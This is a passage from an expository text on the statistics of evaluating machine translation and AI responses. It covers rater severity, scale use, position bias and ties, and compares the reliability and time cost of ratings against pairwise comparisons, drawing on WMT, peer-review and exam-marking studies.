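Subtracting each rater's mean score removes severity, and dividing by the rater's standard deviation removes differences in spread. This is simpler than a latent trait model, and raters do not need to score the same translations as long as each sees a similar mixture of good and bad ones. WMT arranged this in 2018 by giving each task of 100 translations the same proportion from every system. The raw averages are then already nearly fair. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) still standardises by worker, but it reports that raw and standardised scores were closely correlated, and takes this as a sign that the systems' translations were evenly distributed among workers.

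Training does not remove the need to standardise scores. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) describes professional translators who were trained in a detailed scheme for marking errors. Each judged the same number of segments from every system, so their total scores should have been similar, but individual raters differed from the mean by up to 20% for English to German and up to 30% for Chinese to English.

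Giving all raters the same mean also has a drawback, because it amounts to trusting them equally. For this kind of error marking, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tests an alternative that gives more weight to raters who find more errors. The reasoning is that experts seldom mark an error that isn't there but often miss one that is, so a rater who looks harsh may only be thorough. A many-facet model would also adjust for such a rater's apparent harshness. A later section considers severity that reflects a rater's sincere standard.

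### What went wrong with standardising

In 2019 WMT began showing raters whole documents so they could judge each sentence in context. Because documents are long, a task of about 100 sentences could no longer include every system. Raters now saw different mixes of systems, so their mean scores began to reflect the quality of those systems as well as their own severity.

Subtracting each rater's mean to correct for severity can distort the gaps between systems when raters score different systems. Suppose that Lee gives a weak system an average of 40 and a middling one 60, while Hana gives the same middling system 60 and a strong one 80. They are equally severe, since they score the middling system the same. But Lee's mean is 50 and Hana's is 70, so after subtracting the means, the weak system scores −10, the middling one 0 (the average of +10 and −10) and the strong one +10, which shrinks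 the gaps from 20 points to 10. A model that estimates severity and system quality together would estimate equal severity for Lee and Hana, because their scores for the middling system match, and would leave the scores unchanged.

In an example from Knowles, the z-score of a 50 depends on the rater's other three scores. It is 0 if the four scores are 25, 50, 50 and 75; 0.39 if they are 0, 25, 50 and 75; and −0.39 if they are 25, 50, 75 and 100. The rater may have changed, or the batch may have contained one very bad or very good translation, and the formula treats both cases alike.

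To test whether this mattered, Knowles recalculated WMT's rankings from 2018 to 2020 without the human translations. If standardising removed only the differences between raters, the order of the remaining systems should have stayed the same. WMT groups systems into clusters separated by statistically significant differences. These clusters changed in 12 of the 25 rankings based on documents, but in only 1 of the 21 based on separate sentences. Removing the best system changed the order of the others in 17 of the document rankings and none of the sentence rankings.

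Knowles also kept the human translations in and lowered their scores. In the 2020 English to German ranking, this moved one system from significantly below another to significantly above it, although the judgements of both systems were unchanged. Many of the other changes were small, often a swap between two close systems. Still, the bias resembled the one that WMT had hoped to escape by abandoning relative ranking, since a system's result again depended on what was judged alongside it.

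WMT's bookkeeping was also unclear, and it sometimes standardised scores by task instead of by person, so two translations that one rater had scored equally could receive different z-scores. Knowles and Lo found that in extreme cases the rank correlation between a person's scores before and after standardising was only 0.76. Standardising over all of a person's scores preserves their order and any ties, because it is a linear correction with a positive slope. PEBS cannot reverse a preference for the same reason.

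Knowles proposed having all raters score one common set of translations, then using each rater's mean and standard deviation on that set to standardise their other scores. WMT collected such calibration sets in 2022, with up to 100 sentences each. For English to Chinese, the eight raters typically scored another 3,600 segments each, so the common set made up less than 3% of a typical rater's work. For English to Japanese, the 17 raters typically scored only 800 more each, so it made up 11%. By 2025, WMT was giving all raters working on a language the same control task so that it could model their bias and reliability.

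The calibration sets also show that standardising leaves much of the disagreement between raters in place. For English to Japanese, the median rank correlation between two people's scores for the same sentences was 0.25. No adjustment for severity can improve that figure, because the raters put the translations in different orders.

### When comparing is enough

Severity cancels when the same person judges both responses. Subtracting one of Hana's ratings from another removes her severity, just as asking her to choose does. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) uses this by having the same three people judge both translations in every pair, whether they work on the translations separately or side by side. A developer who only needs to know which of two responses to the same prompt is better therefore has no reason to estimate severity. This applies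 to most of the data for training reward models, provided that one person judges both responses in each pair.

A company still needs ratings to decide whether a chatbot's medical answers are good enough to release, and it needs to know whether the raters were harsh.

Sometimes a rater has only one response to judge. A user who clicks thumbs-down has usually seen a single answer, and a reviewer who has watched an AI agent work for three hours may not have time to watch another attempt. The rater's severity then has to be estimated, either from responses that several people have rated or from a reward model that links their ratings. PRISM suggests that a handful of ratings per person is enough to correct scores on a 0 to 100 scale usefully, but not accurately.

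Severity that varies by topic causes errors in both methods. Suppose Hana is one point harsher than Lee about recipes and three points harsher about medical advice. If she compares two answers to the same medical question, the three points cancel. If she compares a recipe with a medical answer, the recipe has a two-point advantage. A rating model with one severity for Hana would probably estimate it at two points, which leaves her recipe ratings one point too high and her medical ratings one point too low, so recipes again have a two-point advantage.

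Estimating a separate severity for every person and topic would fix this, but it would take many ratings. Fifty raters and twenty topics make 1,000 severities, and if each rater scores eight shared responses per topic, estimating them would take 8,000 ratings. Shrinking each person's severity on a topic towards that person's overall severity would reduce the number of ratings needed. A developer who can keep each comparison within one prompt can more easily avoid estimating these severities, because a rater's severity on the topic affects both responses equally and cancels out.

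## Raters who use the scale differently

A correction for severity moves all of Hana's ratings up or down together, so it doesn't help if she gives nearly everything a 3 or a 4 while Lee uses the whole scale. Her ratings are then too low for good responses and too high for bad ones. Asking raters to compare responses instead removes this problem, but not differences in how reliably they pick the better one.

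### Thresholds for each rater

The standard many-facet Rasch model gives every rater the same thresholds. To capture scale use, we can give each rater their own. With one criterion, the model becomes:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = quality − severity_j − threshold_jk

Each rater's thresholds average zero, so severity keeps its meaning. Here are two raters with a severity of 0 who use a scale from 1 to 4:

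| | Thresholds −3, 0, 3 | Thresholds −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 2 or 3 when quality is 0 | 95% | 62% |
| Chance of a 4 when quality is 2 | 24% | 80% |
| Expected rating when quality is 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| Expected rating when quality is −2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

A rater with widely spaced thresholds gives more middle ratings and fewer extreme ones. Thresholds are the borders between categories, so moving them apart makes the middle categories cover a larger range of quality.

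Low discrimination also pulls a rater's average ratings together, but it scatters the individual ratings. If the second rater had a discrimination of 0.5, they would give a response of quality 0 a rating of 1 or 4 in 44% of cases, compared with 5% for the first rater. A single slope per rater, as in PEBS, would be small for both the cautious first rater and the erratic second one. Mignemi and colleagues' model distinguishes them by giving each rater a discrimination as well as a set of thresholds.

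These extra parameters can be hard to estimate, because a seven-point scale gives each rater six thresholds and a crowd worker may have rated only a dozen responses. Mignemi and colleagues recommend estimating each rater separately when a small panel rates many items. With many raters, one can treat them as a sample from a population, so that each person's estimates draw on everyone's data. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* uses fewer parameters, with one set of thresholds for all human raters and another for all language models. It also checks that both groups use all five categories, but a group can pass this check even if some of its members use only the middle ones.

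Skipped categories are harder to handle. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) describe two AI judges rating on a five-point scale. One uses every category, while the other uses only 3, 4 and 5. The first judge's ratings determine four thresholds and the second's only two, so the judges' thresholds are not comparable. Choi and colleagues therefore compare the quality estimates that each judge's ratings imply.

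A model also can't recover distinctions that a rater never recorded. The psychiatrist who gave a 2 to 332 of 360 responses may have had a clear idea of which of those 332 were better, but the ratings don't show it.

### Nine language models on a hate speech scale

In August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether language models use a rating scale the way people do. The ten items in their hate speech data range from a comment's general sentiment, through insults and dehumanisation, to calls for violence and genocide. Most items have five possible answers, for example, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Earlier researchers had calibrated the scale with ratings from 11,143 people. Nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions about 5,990 of the comments.

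Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a many-facet Rasch model to the language models' answers alone. Its scores put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.916. This comparison used the merged answer categories that had worked for people.

The original five answers worked less well. On a good scale, each threshold is higher than the last. This was true for four items, including sentiment and respect, but the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide were in no consistent order. To see why order matters, suppose the threshold between "disagree" and "neither" is 1, and the threshold between "neither" and "agree" is 0. "Neither" is then more likely than "disagree" only for comments above 1, and more likely than "agree" only for comments below 0, so it is never the most likely answer.

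Agreement statistics did not reveal the violence item's disordered thresholds. On a separate set of 70 comments, the nine models' answers to this item had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. High agreement can easily occur with disordered thresholds, because if all nine models jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at about the same point, they agree closely and leave the middle categories nearly empty. The genocide item had an alpha of 0.547, the lowest of the ten items.

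Sachdeva and Boudol estimated one set of thresholds per item from all nine models together, so the results describe the questions more than the raters and don't show that any particular model misuses the scale. People also had trouble with the five answers on genocide, so the scale's creators merged them. Five degrees of agreement may be too many for this item, since a comment either calls for mass killing or it doesn't.

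Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the models on the human scale, using the 70 comments that each had more than 200 human ratings. Higher scores mean more hateful, so a less severe rater calls a comment hateful more readily. All nine models were less severe than the median person, from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers were therefore about three times GPT-5.4's. In a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe, and so closer to people.

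A model's overall severity did not predict its answers to every item. All nine models gave the overall "hate speech" label more readily than their severity predicted, but they generally endorsed the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide less readily than predicted. About 88% of both people and models labelled one comment about violence towards disabled people as a call for violence, but 75% of people and only 11% of models (one in nine) labelled it as a call for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models read the gravest items more literally. If so, people and models understand the question differently, and adjusting severity or thresholds would only hide that difference.

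The models' severity also depended on the identity of the people a comment targeted and on the order of the questions. When the questions started with genocide instead of sentiment, most models were less likely to call comments hateful. The change was statistically significant for the four least capable models, whose odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84.

### Reliability in comparisons

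Choosing between two responses requires no thresholds, so severity, centrality and skipped categories do not affect the choice, but discrimination still does. If one response is better by one unit, a rater with discrimination 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time, and a rater with discrimination 2 prefers it 88% of the time.

A model that ignores this difference between raters distorts the scores. If the two raters judge different prompts, the model estimates a real gap of 1 as 0.5 on one rater's prompts and 2 on the other's. If they judge the same pairs equally often, it estimates real gaps of 1, 2 and 3 as 1.1, 1.8 and 2.3, so it underestimates large gaps.

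One remedy is to estimate a reliability for each rater. Xie and colleagues do this by multiplying the difference between two items' scores by a factor γ specific to the rater. Doubling every γ and halving every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so the model needs a constraint, such as requiring the γs to average 1. An earlier model, Crowd-BT (Chen and colleagues, 2013), also estimated reliabilities and scores together.

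Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, present a Bayesian successor called BBQ, first released in 2025. It assumes that rater r makes an informed judgement with probability q_r and otherwise tosses a coin:

P(r prefers i to h) = q_r × σ(score_i − score_h) + (1 − q_r) × 1/2

Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time is the same formula with q = 0.9 for everybody. The formula describes a different kind of unreliability from low discrimination, although one can only tell them apart when the gap is large:

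| Chance of preferring the better response | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination 0.5 | 62% | 88% |
| Informed half the time (q = 0.5) | 62% | 74% |

The first rater has trouble with fine distinctions but notices obvious differences. The second often isn't paying attention and would choose the better response at most 75% of the time, however obvious the difference.

BBQ fits the model by repeating three steps:

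1. For each comparison, calculate the probability that it was informed. With q = 0.5, this is 64% for a choice that the current scores make 90% likely, and 17% for a choice that they make 10% likely.
2. Set each rater's q to the average of these probabilities, adjusted towards a prior expectation.
3. Recalculate the scores, giving each comparison a weight equal to its probability of being informed.

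BBQ's fitting method guarantees that no cycle makes the fit worse, while Crowd-BT's does not. Aczel and colleagues report that BBQ's rankings are more robust to noisy raters than those of a plain Bradley-Terry model. Aczel and Theis worked for Mabyduck, a company that offers rankings based on such models and paid for one of the datasets.

Both kinds of reliability parameter measure a rater's agreement with the other raters, as summarised by the scores, so BBQ may treat the only rater who checks the facts as if they were choosing at random.

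### Position bias

Some people tend to choose the response they see first, or the one on the left. Unlike severity, position bias favours only one of the two responses, so it does not cancel. Statisticians model it in the same way as home advantage in sport, by adding a term to the log-odds:

log-odds that j prefers the first response = score_first − score_second + bias_j

If the bias is 0.4, the first of two equally good responses wins 60% of the time. A developer who always shows the new model's response first will overestimate its score by 0.4, and collecting more comparisons in the same order won't reveal the error.

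Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring either model, but it doesn't remove the effect entirely. Suppose one response is better by 1. A rater with a bias of 0.4 prefers it 80% of the time when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. The average is 72%, close to the 73% expected without bias. With a bias of 2, the rates are 95% and 27%, and their average of 61% makes the gap look like 0.45 instead of 1. A strong position bias resembles low discrimination unless the developer records the order and estimates the bias.

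### Ties and degrees of preference

Allowing ties brings thresholds back, because each rater has to decide how close two responses must be to count as equal. The statistician Roger Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1970. If the first response is better by some gap, the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss are in the proportions:

e^(gap/2) : ν : e^(−gap/2)

A larger ν means more ties. For a gap of 1, two raters with different values of ν would behave as follows:

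| | ν = 0.5 | ν = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better response | 60% | 39% |
| Calls it a tie | 18% | 47% |
| Prefers the worse response | 22% | 14% |
| Better response's share of decided pairs | 73% | 73% |

Taking the log-odds of neighbouring outcomes shows what kind of model this is:

log(P(win) / P(tie)) = gap/2 − ln ν

log(P(tie) / P(loss)) = gap/2 + ln ν

These are the equations of a three-category rating scale with thresholds at −ln ν and ln ν. A comparison that allows ties is therefore a rating of the pair, and people can differ in how much of the scale they use. Discarding the ties removes this difference in Davidson's model, because each item's expected share of wins among the decided comparisons does not depend on ν. The calculation is similar to the one used to turn approvals into comparisons.

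This result depends on the model. In an alternative by Rao and Kupper (1967), the first response wins with probability e^a / (e^a + λe^b), where a and b are the two scores and a larger λ means more ties. For a gap of 1 and λ = 2, the better response wins 79% of decided pairs, compared with 73% when there are no ties (λ = 1), so discarding ties exaggerates the gap for raters who often declare them.

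Degrees of preference, such as "slightly better" and "much better", add more thresholds. A cautious rater may say "slightly better" where another says "much better", even when both see the same difference. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) collected 2,696 votes from seven people comparing AI-generated videos and weighted each vote by the rater's stated confidence. This gives more influence to people who habitually say they are sure.

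Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, report that the developers of Llama 3 collected four degrees of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the pairs with weaker preferences. Under such a rule, a cautious rater's work is more likely to end up in the bin. Liu and colleagues instead turn each label into a number z between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better", and train the reward model with:

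loss = −z × log σ(gap) − (1 − z) × log σ(−gap)

With z = 1, this is the ordinary reward model loss. For a single pair with z = 0.75, the loss is lowest when σ(gap) = 0.75, so the reward model learns a gap of 1.10 instead of pushing the scores ever further apart.

The method assumes the labels are unbiased, meaning their average over raters equals the share of people who prefer the first response. Suppose that share is 90%. Raters who say "better" (z = 1) 60% of the time and "slightly better" (z = 0.75) 40% of the time satisfy the assumption, because their average is 0.9. If they all cautiously say "slightly better", the average is 0.75 and the reward model learns a gap of 1.10 instead of 2.20.

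Liu and colleagues propose telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Instructions like this may not be enough. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) notes that the AI conference NeurIPS asked its reviewers in 2016 to give a 3 or higher to the top 30% of papers, but nearly 60% of reviews gave a 3 or higher.

In an experiment, finer labels improved two small reward models. On RewardBench, a standard test, the accuracy of a model based on Llama rose from 76.7% with two labels to 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The accuracy of a model based on Gemma rose from 82.4% with two labels to 85.8% with either three or five. However, a larger reward model had generated all the labels in a way that made them unbiased by construction. The experiment therefore shows that finer labels help if people use them as intended, but not whether people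 do use them that way.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. They conclude that some ties help, but the RewardBench results were inconsistent. For both models, accuracy was slightly lower with half the pairs tied than with none. With only ties, the reward models learned nothing useful, since giving every response the same score fits such data perfectly.

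### When ratings beat rankings

Keeping only the order of each person's ratings throws away useful information, though it seems the safest choice when people use scales so differently. Wang and Shah (2018) prove in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* that this is true even if nothing is known about how anyone uses the scale.

In the simplest case Wang and Shah consider, two reviewers each rate a different item. Neither reviewer has ranked anything, so a method that uses only rankings must guess and will be right half the time. Wang and Shah's method chooses the item with the higher rating with probability (1 + w)/2, where w grows with the difference between the two ratings, for example w = difference / (1 + difference).

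Suppose X has quality 6 and Y has quality 5. Lee reports the quality exactly, and Hana reports two points less. A coin toss decides which of them rates X and which rates Y.

| | Lee rates X, Hana rates Y | Hana rates X, Lee rates Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of X and Y | 6 and 3 | 4 and 5 |
| Higher rating | X, by 3 | Y, by 1 |
| Chance of choosing X | 87.5% | 25% |

The method correctly chooses X 56% of the time on average, whereas always trusting the higher rating would be right only half the time. To see why it works in general, let L and H be the functions that turn quality into Lee's and Hana's ratings. X's lead over Y is L(X) − H(Y) under one assignment and H(X) − L(Y) under the other. The sum of the two leads is:

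[L(X) − L(Y)] + [H(X) − H(Y)]

Both brackets are positive because each reviewer would rate the better item higher. If one of the leads is negative, and so misleading, the other must be positive and larger in absolute value. Trusting large differences more than small ones therefore does better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that each reviewer's ratings rise strictly with quality and that the assignment is random. The choice must also involve chance, since Wang and Shah prove that no fixed rule beats guessing in every case. Comparing means or medians also fails to beat guessing in every case when each item has many reviewers. Wang and Shah extend the result to full rankings, where each reviewer rates a random pair of items and every true order is equally likely. The main proofs assume ratings without random error, although the two-item result also holds with error. On a scale with few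 categories, the method might only match the ranking methods, not beat them.

The theorem does not establish how large the advantage is. If Hana were 100 points harsher than Lee, the method would beat guessing by only about 0.005 percentage points. Guarding against every possible scale also makes the method less accurate when the reviewers use the scale in the same way. In Wang and Shah's simulation of this case, the method chose correctly just over 60% of the time, while taking the higher rating would always have been right.

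A more practical compromise is to assume that each reviewer's scale is a straight-line function of quality. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) establishes exactly when this assumption lets one recover the true qualities, provided the ratings contain no random error. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) found that estimating the lines considerably reduced ranking errors in a simulation with 100 papers and three reviews each. But real reviewers may not follow straight lines. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, a programme chair of the 2012 ICML conference, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

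None of this shows that developers should ask for ratings instead of comparisons. Wang and Shah compare ratings with the rankings implied by those same ratings, as if both were equally easy to collect. They acknowledge that in quick crowd tasks, rankings are often faster to give and may not match the ratings. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* estimates the time each takes for summaries of research papers. Sorting ten summaries takes about an hour, or six minutes per summary, while scoring one takes about 15 minutes, so twenty sorts take as much time per summary as eight scores.

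Coarse ratings can also contain much less information than rankings. Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, study people who agree completely on the order of the items but rate each one only thumbs-up or thumbs-down, using unknown personal thresholds. These ratings distinguish two items only if somebody's threshold lies between them. Ranking n items almost perfectly therefore requires on the order of n² people, whereas ranking them from comparisons requires only about n log n judgements. For 100 responses, that is roughly 10,000 people against several hundred comparisons.

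When raters choose between only two categories, differences between their thresholds make a ranking possible. If everyone had the same threshold, even a million people could only divide the responses into two groups. *Two is better than one* (2026) therefore proposes deliberately giving people different two-category scales. A developer could ask some raters whether a response is acceptable and others whether it is excellent, and would then know roughly where each person's threshold lies.

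## Is a comparison more reliable than a rating?

Someone who rates 50 responses makes 50 judgements. The same responses form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs, so someone who compares them can make up to 1,225 judgements. If the comparisons give more reliable scores, meaning scores that would change less if other people did the judging, this may be because people are better at choosing than at rating, or because the comparisons contain more judgements. Developers pay for people's time, so they also need to know which format is more reliable for the same number of hours.

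### Fifteen experts and 150 paintings

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, collected ratings and comparisons from the same people about the same items. Their dataset, PPAINT, contains 150 Chinese paintings, 50 in each of three categories (flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures). Five experts per category judged brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5 on each dimension, and could look at reference paintings illustrating each level. After two days' rest, they compared 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category, choosing the better painting or a tie on each dimension. This produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

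Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's judgements into a ranking of the 50 paintings. For the comparisons, they used Elo, the chess system that updates two players' scores after each game. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if five experts produce identical rankings and averages 0.2 if they rank at random. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension. Differences in the experts' severity cannot explain the gap, because severity does not affect an expert's ranking.

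The difference might come from the number of judgements, since on each dimension an expert rated a painting once but compared it with about 24 others. Zhao and colleagues therefore converted the ratings into comparisons on the same 612 pairs, according to which painting each expert had rated higher. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, and on 28.7% when the comparisons were derived from their ratings. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the derived ones.

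This is evidence that direct comparison helps even on a single pair, but part of the gap may come from ties on the coarse rating scale. One expert gave 81% of paintings a 1 or a 5, so at least about a third of the pairs were tied on that expert's ratings. The experts had also seen every painting before they started comparing, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have helped.

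The control equalises the number of pairs but not the time spent. Rating took the 15 experts about 7 hours in total, and comparing took 108 hours. Each painting took roughly half a minute to rate on all five dimensions, and each pair took about 40 seconds to compare, so nearly all the extra time came from the number of pairs.

We can estimate how reliable ratings would be if the time spent on comparisons went to collecting more ratings instead. The two values of W correspond to average correlations between two experts' rankings of about 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of two people's scores as 2r / (1 + r), where r is the reliability of one person's scores. Averaging two experts' ratings should therefore give a reliability of about 0.77, slightly better than one expert's comparisons. Two experts spent about an hour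 on their ratings, while one expert spent about seven hours on comparisons.

The comparisons may have needed less than seven hours. When Zhao and colleagues used an AI model as the judge, the ranking from 612 pairs correlated at 0.986 with the ranking from all 1,225, and most of the improvement came well before the 612th pair. They did not repeat this test with the experts' comparisons.

### Anchoring the paintings' scores

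Zhao and colleagues also combined the two formats, using a few ratings as anchors for the comparison scores. For each category and dimension, they chose up to two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, picking those on which the experts' ratings agreed most. They then ran Elo on the comparisons 150 times, and after each pass moved the anchors part of the way back towards their rated levels. A final formula put every painting on the original scale:

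score = 1 + 4 × σ(a × Elo score + b)

The values of a and b come from fitting the formula to the anchors. As a check, Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure with Davidson's version of the Bradley-Terry model, which allows ties. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.995 and differed by an average of 0.16 points. Without anchors, the average difference was 0.28 points.

The close match shows that the choice between Elo and Bradley-Terry hardly matters here. It does not show that the scores are accurate, since both methods used the same comparisons and anchors. Agreement among the five experts does not show this either, because they could all have overlooked the same thing. With exam essays, researchers can also check the scores against the pupils' results in other exams.

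### Essays that examiners marked and compared

*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (Benton and Gallacher, 2018) compares marking with pairwise judgement on 150 essays from an English Language exam for 16-year-olds. Seventeen examiners had marked every essay out of 40. Another sixteen had compared essays in randomly chosen pairs, with each essay appearing in about 13 comparisons. The measure of each method was how well its scores correlated with the pupils' coursework in English Language and their overall results in English Literature.

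| Method | Minutes per essay | Correlation with Language | Correlation with Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.482 | 0.540 |
| One mark, standardised by examiner | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two marks, averaged | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Two marks, standardised and averaged | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| About 13 comparisons | 23.5 | 0.572 | 0.611 |
| Average of 17 marks | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

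Comparisons predicted the other results better than a single mark did, but they took more than three times as long. Standardising the marks removed between a third and a half of the difference in predictive accuracy. Two standardised marks predicted the results about as well as the comparisons did and took 60% as long. The times are approximate because the software timed the comparisons, while the examiners estimated their own marking times in a questionnaire.

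To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the number of judgements, Benton and Gallacher replaced every real comparison with an artificial one. If the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, for example, Benton and Gallacher looked up the marks that the first marker had given those essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, breaking ties at random. Scores from these artificial comparisons correlated at 0.562 with Language and 0.650 with Literature, about the same as scores from the real ones. Benton and Gallacher conclude that any advantage of comparison comes from the number of judgements and the statistical model, and that putting two essays side by side does not improve the judgement.

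The experiment supports that conclusion, but the examiners who compared directly made equally useful choices in a quarter of the time. Each artificial comparison required two marks, or about 14 minutes of work, while a real one took 3.5 minutes. However, the examiners who made the real comparisons had experience of marking this exam and the seventeen markers did not, which may have favoured the comparisons.

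The artificial comparisons also show that turning a mark into a win or a loss loses a lot of information. They used marks from about 13 examiners per essay, but predicted the other results no better than two standardised marks did.

### How much information is in one judgement?

To estimate how much information a choice loses, suppose the difference between someone's ratings of two responses equals the true gap in quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a comparison contains the same error, but we see only whether the result is positive or negative. If the responses are nearly equal in quality, the variance of the gap estimated from comparisons is π/2, or about 1.57, times the variance from the same number of rating pairs. We would therefore need about 157 comparisons to estimate the gap as precisely as with 100 pairs of ratings.

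Comparing would make up for this loss if it reduced the standard deviation of the error to 0.8 times its value for ratings, since 0.8² × 1.57 ≈ 1. The loss is greater when one response is clearly better. If the gap is twice the standard deviation of the error, people choose the better response 98% of the time, and each choice gives about a fifth as much information about the size of the gap as a choice between two equally good responses.

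Ratings have a further advantage in a large pool of responses, because each rating places a response relative to all the others, while the result of a comparison depends on two unknown scores. If people read the same number of responses in both formats, the error in comparisons would have to fall to about 0.56 to match the ratings. These figures assume a fine rating scale and equally severe raters. Coarse scales and uncorrected differences in severity reduce the advantage of ratings.

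Whether comparing reduces the error enough depends on the task. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave seven tasks to crowd workers, who either entered a number for each item or chose the larger of two. A later version, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), gives results for three tasks: counting spelling mistakes, estimating distances between cities and identifying the pitch of piano notes. It gives these results before and after combining five workers' answers.

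| | Spelling | Distance | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the wrong order, from comparisons | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Pairs in the wrong order, from numbers | 42% | 20% | 29% |
| Median time for comparisons | 316 s | 84 s | 66 s |
| Median time for numbers | 525 s | 144 s | 134 s |
| Error after combining, from comparisons | 0.358 | 0.168 | 0.444 |
| Error after combining, from numbers | 0.350 | 0.330 | 0.508 |

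Workers were faster at comparing than at giving numerical ratings in all seven tasks, and their comparisons put more pairs in the right order in all five tasks that had correct answers. On spelling, though, the advantage was only two percentage points, and after the workers' answers were combined, numerical ratings did as well as comparisons or slightly better. In one of the two tasks without correct answers, judging advertising slogans, workers disagreed slightly more when comparing (44%) than when giving ratings (42%).

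*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* also proves that, with enough data, the better format depends on the size of the errors and the range of quality, not on the number of items or judgements. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

### Quick ratings from several people

Ratings may take longer partly because people are asked for more detail than they need to give. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested a simpler kind of rating, levels-only marking. Examiners normally choose a level and then a mark within it. In levels-only marking, they chose only a level, from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, and the two numbers added up to a score out of ten.

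Walland and Benton divided 450 essays from the 2019 English Language exam into three sets of 150 with the same distribution of marks. Examiners scored one set by levels only, compared pairs from another, and ranked packs of ten from the third. On average, a levels-only rating took 3.1 minutes, a comparison 3.7, a ranking of ten essays 30.6, and a normal mark 8.9. The last column of the table gives the correlation with the pupils' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

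| Method | Judgements per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal marking | 1 | 149 | – | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Levels only | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels only | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons | 18.7 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
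| Ranking packs of ten | 7.5 | 381 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

Three levels-only ratings predicted performance on the other essay as well as ten comparisons did, in about half the time. Together, the three ratings took about as long as one normal mark and correlated significantly better with performance on the other essay than that mark did. The differences among levels-only marking, comparison and ranking were not statistically significant, partly because each method used different essays. The times exclude training and supervision, and comparisons may need less of both.

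Walland and Benton cite a follow-up in which examiners scored the other essay by comparison instead of marking it. The predictive value of the comparisons did not change, which addresses the objection that using marks for that essay favours marking methods.

For a developer, this suggests asking three people for quick ratings instead of one person for a careful one. But levels-only marking relied on experienced examiners and written descriptions of each level, so untrained crowd workers might not do as well.

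### Why adaptive comparisons look so reliable

In Walland and Benton's study, ranking essays in packs of ten had the highest reliability but low predictive value. This may be partly because the essays in that set were somewhat harder to predict to begin with. But a reliability coefficient can also be too high, especially in adaptive comparative judgement, where software uses earlier results to pair essays of similar quality.

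The usual coefficient is scale separation reliability. It estimates the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality:

reliability = (variance of scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of scores

If the scores have a standard deviation of 1 and each has a standard error of 0.5, reliability is (1 − 0.25) / 1 = 0.75. If the standard deviation doubles and the standard errors stay the same, reliability rises to (4 − 0.25) / 4 = 0.94.

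Adaptive pairing can spread the scores even when all the essays are equally good. Suppose judges choose between such essays at random. An essay that wins its first comparison next meets another winner. If it wins again, the model gives it extra credit for beating a strong opponent, although that opponent had only been lucky too. Lucky essays therefore move up and unlucky ones move down, and the software rarely makes the pairings between high and low essays that could correct the mistake. The standard errors stay small because the model treats each pairing as close and informative. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that the reliability coefficient can exceed 0.8 even when the data are random.

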